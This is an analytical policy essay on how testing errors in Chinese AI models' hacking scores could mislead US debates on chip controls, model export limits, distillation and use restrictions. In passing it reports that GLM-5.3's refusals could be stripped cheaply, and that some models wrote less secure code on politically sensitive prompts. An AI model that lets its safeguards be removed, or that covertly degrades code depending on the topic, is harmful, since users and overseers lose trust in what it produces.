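The Pentagon bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek. In a July letter, Republican senator Cotton (2026) urged Lutnick to extend the ban to other Chinese models and to all federal contractors. Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Private companies still use Chinese models widely.

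The table shows how errors in Chinese models' cyber scores could mislead each debate.

| Policy | How cyber scores enter the argument | If the scores are too low | If the scores are too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales to China | People take the gap as a measure of how well the limits work | The limits look more effective than they are | The limits look less effective than they are |
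| Limits on exporting US models | The best Chinese model shows what foreign users could switch to | Officials may keep a limit that no longer protects much | Officials may lift a limit that still does |
| Action against distillation | People take weak scores as a sign that copies are inferior | Copying seems to transfer less hacking skill than it does | Copying seems to transfer more |
| Limits on using Chinese models | High scores make the models seem more dangerous, and also more useful to defenders | Officials underrate both the danger and the usefulness | Officials overrate both |

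### What a gap shows about chip controls

Supporters of chip controls can read a large gap as proof that the controls work, while opponents can read it as proof that the United States doesn't need them. A small gap lends itself to two readings as well: the controls have failed, or the government should tighten them. Each reading assumes something about what would have happened otherwise:

effect of the controls = gap with the controls − gap without them

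Tests estimate only the gap with the controls. In this invented example, the measured gap is six months in every row.

| Gap with the controls | Gap without them | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months longer |
| 6 months | 6 months | None |
| 6 months | 8 months | 2 months shorter |

If testers had underrated the Chinese models and the real gap were four months, the effects in the three rows would be +2, −2 and −4 months. Underrating Chinese models makes chip controls look more effective than they are. A constant error would cancel out in a comparison of the gap before and after the controls began, but the cyber estimates only cover models from 2025 and 2026, so they don't allow that comparison. Estimates also differ on whether the gap has been narrowing recently.

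Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), comes close to arguing that chip controls shortened the American lead. According to a Chinese digest, Huxiu's *卡脖子”四年，美国智库终于承认：把中国逼成了最强对手* (2026), Williams puts open-weight models only four to six months behind closed ones and attributes much of China's strength in open-weight AI to the American controls. Open weights let Chinese companies spread their models with less reliance on foreign hardware. The digest's headline goes further and presents the analysis as an admission that the controls turned China into America's strongest rival, though the analysis still puts American models ahead.

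Export controls could push Chinese laboratories towards open weights without making their models better. Kyle Chan, quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, says the controls have limited the laboratories' computing power and made open weights more attractive, but do not fully explain the choice. A company short of chips can release its weights and let others host the model. Wider use may then lead to better models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption, but a hacking score can't show how much of a model's ability came from that cycle.

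McGuire bases his case for tighter controls more on how Moonshot kept the gap small than on the gap's size. He interprets the joint test as showing that K3 is about six months behind in hacking. He also cites the White House's statement that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American laboratories. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) likewise describes extensive smuggling of restricted chips. If these accounts are right, Moonshot partly evaded the controls, so K3's score is little evidence of what well-enforced controls would do. If they are wrong, the score would suggest that China can stay within six months using hardware it can legally get. Investigators could settle the matter with purchase records and data-centre logs, but not with more hacking tests.

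The November rule closes the kind of route that Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand. K3 and K3.1 Pro came out before it took effect, so their scores can't show whether it works. The first useful evidence will come from models that Chinese companies start training under the rule. Even then, a wider gap between Chinese and American models could have other causes, such as faster progress in America.

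GLM-5.1 matched Claude Opus 4.7 in Iozzo's bug-finding experiment, and Z.ai reportedly trained it on Huawei hardware. Iozzo argues that if a Chinese company can reach that level without American chips, the case for withholding them is weaker. But he acknowledges that he tested only one bug in few runs. The result also doesn't show how much longer the training took on Huawei's chips, or how many such models Z.ai could train. GLM-5.1 is a useful counterexample to the claim that Chinese developers can't build strong models without American hardware, but it is poor evidence that the hardware makes no difference.

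Cyber tests also barely measure how many copies of a model a company can run, which is one of the main things chips determine. AISI can estimate a model's skill from ten attempts at a network, but a government that wanted to attack thousands of networks at once would need far more computing power. A shortage of chips could stop it even if its model scored as well as an American one. Critics who treat a small gap in scores as proof that the controls failed overlook this. However, limits on chip sales to China don't restrain a criminal elsewhere who downloads a Chinese model and rents American chips. McGuire would address this by controlling the use of American chips anywhere in the world to run Chinese models.

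Advocates rarely say what result would change their minds. In 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the government to double down on export controls and also to prepare for their failure, as CyberScoop reported. Doing both is prudent, but it means that neither a large gap nor a small one would count against the recommendation. Another Just Security article draws the opposite conclusion from China's progress, arguing that a strategy of denial suits a world that no longer exists. It cites Chinese firms' increasingly capable models, which are evidence that the controls did not stop progress but don't establish whether they slowed it.

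### Limits on exporting American models

GuidePoint Security cited GLM-5.2's cyber scores as evidence that export controls on AI models had failed their first real test. If failure means that the controls let Z.ai build the model, the dates don't support this claim. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after Anthropic shut off access to its own models, so Z.ai must have trained the model before the controls existed.

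A better version of the argument is that foreign users could simply switch.

 

According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the restrictions helped Chinese developers, whose cheaper open-weight models were close in capability, and showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off their access. Those harms are real, but they depend more on price and reliability than on hacking ability.

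GLM-5.2, the substitute, was much weaker at hacking than the export-controlled models. CAISI and AISI placed it near Claude Opus 4.6, well below even Mythos Preview. In June, a foreign company could switch to GLM-5.2 for programming help with little loss, but an attacker could not get Mythos's skill at building exploits from it. That would change only if the scores greatly understated GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

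By December, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks, so a renewed control on Mythos 5 would withhold much less from someone planning that kind of attack. It might still withhold some skill at exploit development, which AISI did not test. Officials who impose such a control would need to keep testing the available substitutes, because the control's value can fall within months while the burden on legitimate users stays the same.

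### Distillation and the quality of copies

The White House memorandum of April 2026 described distilled models as inferior to the originals. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee concluded in November that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Both claims can be right, since a copy can be worse than the original and still better than what its developer could have built alone. But they imply different harms. If copies are much worse at hacking, distillation is mainly a commercial problem. McGuire worries that American companies won't be able to justify spending billions on training if competitors can copy the results for free.

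Kimi K3's exploit scores can't show whether Moonshot copied Claude, because other differences in training also affect them. McGuire says that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its writing resembles Claude Fable's, which are more direct signs of copying. These signs are only suggestive, since text written by Claude is common on the web and could have entered the training data from there. Records of fraudulent accounts and their requests are better evidence, and they do not depend on how well the resulting model performs.

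Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique. A developer could measure its contribution by training two versions of a model, one with the copied outputs and one without. Moonshot made a similar comparison when it cut hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro, but it has little reason to publish one about distillation.

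### The House report and limits on using Chinese models

The House committees published their report on 20 November after examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor programming tool, as examples of American companies that rely on Chinese models. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and evaluating such models systematically (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

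The committees wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cited Anthropic's assessment that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. This is thin evidence about the gap, because five months is only slightly less than six and falls within AISI's range of four to seven months.

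The committees have stronger evidence for their claims about what GLM-5.3 can do. CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Bot Mutiny reports the committees' finding that someone could reduce its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. CNAS (2026), a think tank, had argued in June for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. Judging what they can do has a practical advantage, because errors in testing American models don't affect the result.

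However, even an accurate cyber score is weak support for limiting which models American companies can use. GLM-5.3's skill at hacking does not make it a dangerous customer-service assistant, and barring Airbnb from using a model would not stop criminals from downloading it. The committees themselves cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such limits would have done little to prevent those break-ins.

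The stronger argument for such limits concerns how Chinese models behave when a company relies on them, and the committees' warning about "ordinary evaluations" also fits best here. Their evidence includes research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. Just Security reports that in tests by the security company CrowdStrike, such topics made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws.

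An average can easily hide an effect like that. Take a model that writes seriously flawed code in 20% of ordinary cases and 30% of politically sensitive ones. These rates are invented. A test with 1,000 ordinary prompts and 10 sensitive ones would give an expected rate of

(1,000 × 20% + 10 × 30%) / 1,010 ≈ 20.1%

Nobody would notice the difference from 20%, but an evaluator who compared equal numbers of both kinds of prompt probably would. So the finding is a good reason to add tests of the code that Chinese models write. It does not show that these models have hacking skills that CAISI and AISI missed, because writing insecure code, by accident or design, is different from breaking into a system.

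How much test results matter would depend on the legal route. The Commerce Department can restrict foreign technology through its Information and Communications Technology and Services programme, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents. In 2024, the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, regardless of how well the product worked. A similar ban on Moonshot would not require cyber scores. The 2025 rule on Chinese connected cars instead defined a category of technology. A similar rule for AI could use test results to decide which models and uses it covers. A model could then escape restrictions because it was underrated, or face them because it was overrated.

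### China's proposed controls

China may also restrict its own AI exports. On 16 October 2026, its Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

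The exemption protects models that anyone can already download, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A new model would not yet be public, so its developer might need a licence, and even a simplified procedure gives officials a chance to refuse. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. CNAS (2026) noted an earlier sign of such a shift in July, when it wrote that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release.

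Beijing also has reasons to keep allowing open-weight releases. The Jamestown Foundation describes Beijing's support for them as a hedge against American bans on computing hardware. A ministry weighing that benefit against the risk of misuse could well look at cyber scores, and it would be more likely to approve a model that testers had underrated.

If China did hold back its strongest models, the measured lag of open-weight models would grow even though Chinese progress had not slowed. American officials could then mistake the effect of a Chinese export control for the success of their own. Outside evaluators would also no longer be able to run those models on their own servers, which would make the mistake harder to correct.

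### CAISI inside the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department contains both CAISI, which tests Chinese models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. CAISI has assessed models from Z.ai, a company on the department's Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations the department considers a threat to American interests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, has used its results politically. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, he announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Critics already distrusted the evaluation for political reasons. Lutnick's statement shows which result he would welcome, but not that anyone altered the scores.

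There is more evidence of interference with CAISI's leadership and publications than with its scores. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee, wrote to Lutnick in August that the government had ousted one CAISI director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and that the next, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. He cited press reports that CAISI had been unable to publish some model assessments and had stopped publishing its findings on censorship in Chinese models. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and he relies on press reports that he asks Lutnick to explain.

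In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official says he saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. He says the results then sat for months because the department's leaders were indecisive. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, eight months after R1's release.

The published scores are well supported, since AISI, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute all got broadly similar results for GLM-5.2. CAISI has also published findings that count against a claim of American dominance, including that GLM-5.2 lags by little more than four months in hacking.

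There is also little sign that CAISI's scores drive chip policy, and officials evidently did not need a particular hacking score to tighten chip controls. BIS (2026) said that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

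The greater danger is that officials delay or withhold accurate results. If they released only the tests in which American models did well, readers would get the wrong impression even if every published score were correct. Joint assessments make selective release harder because a foreign partner also holds the data. The joint test of Kimi K3 took a week, and *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes making such tests routine among allies, with about $60 million a year for CAISI. CAISI could also announce a publication date before each test begins, so outsiders would notice if a result were missing.
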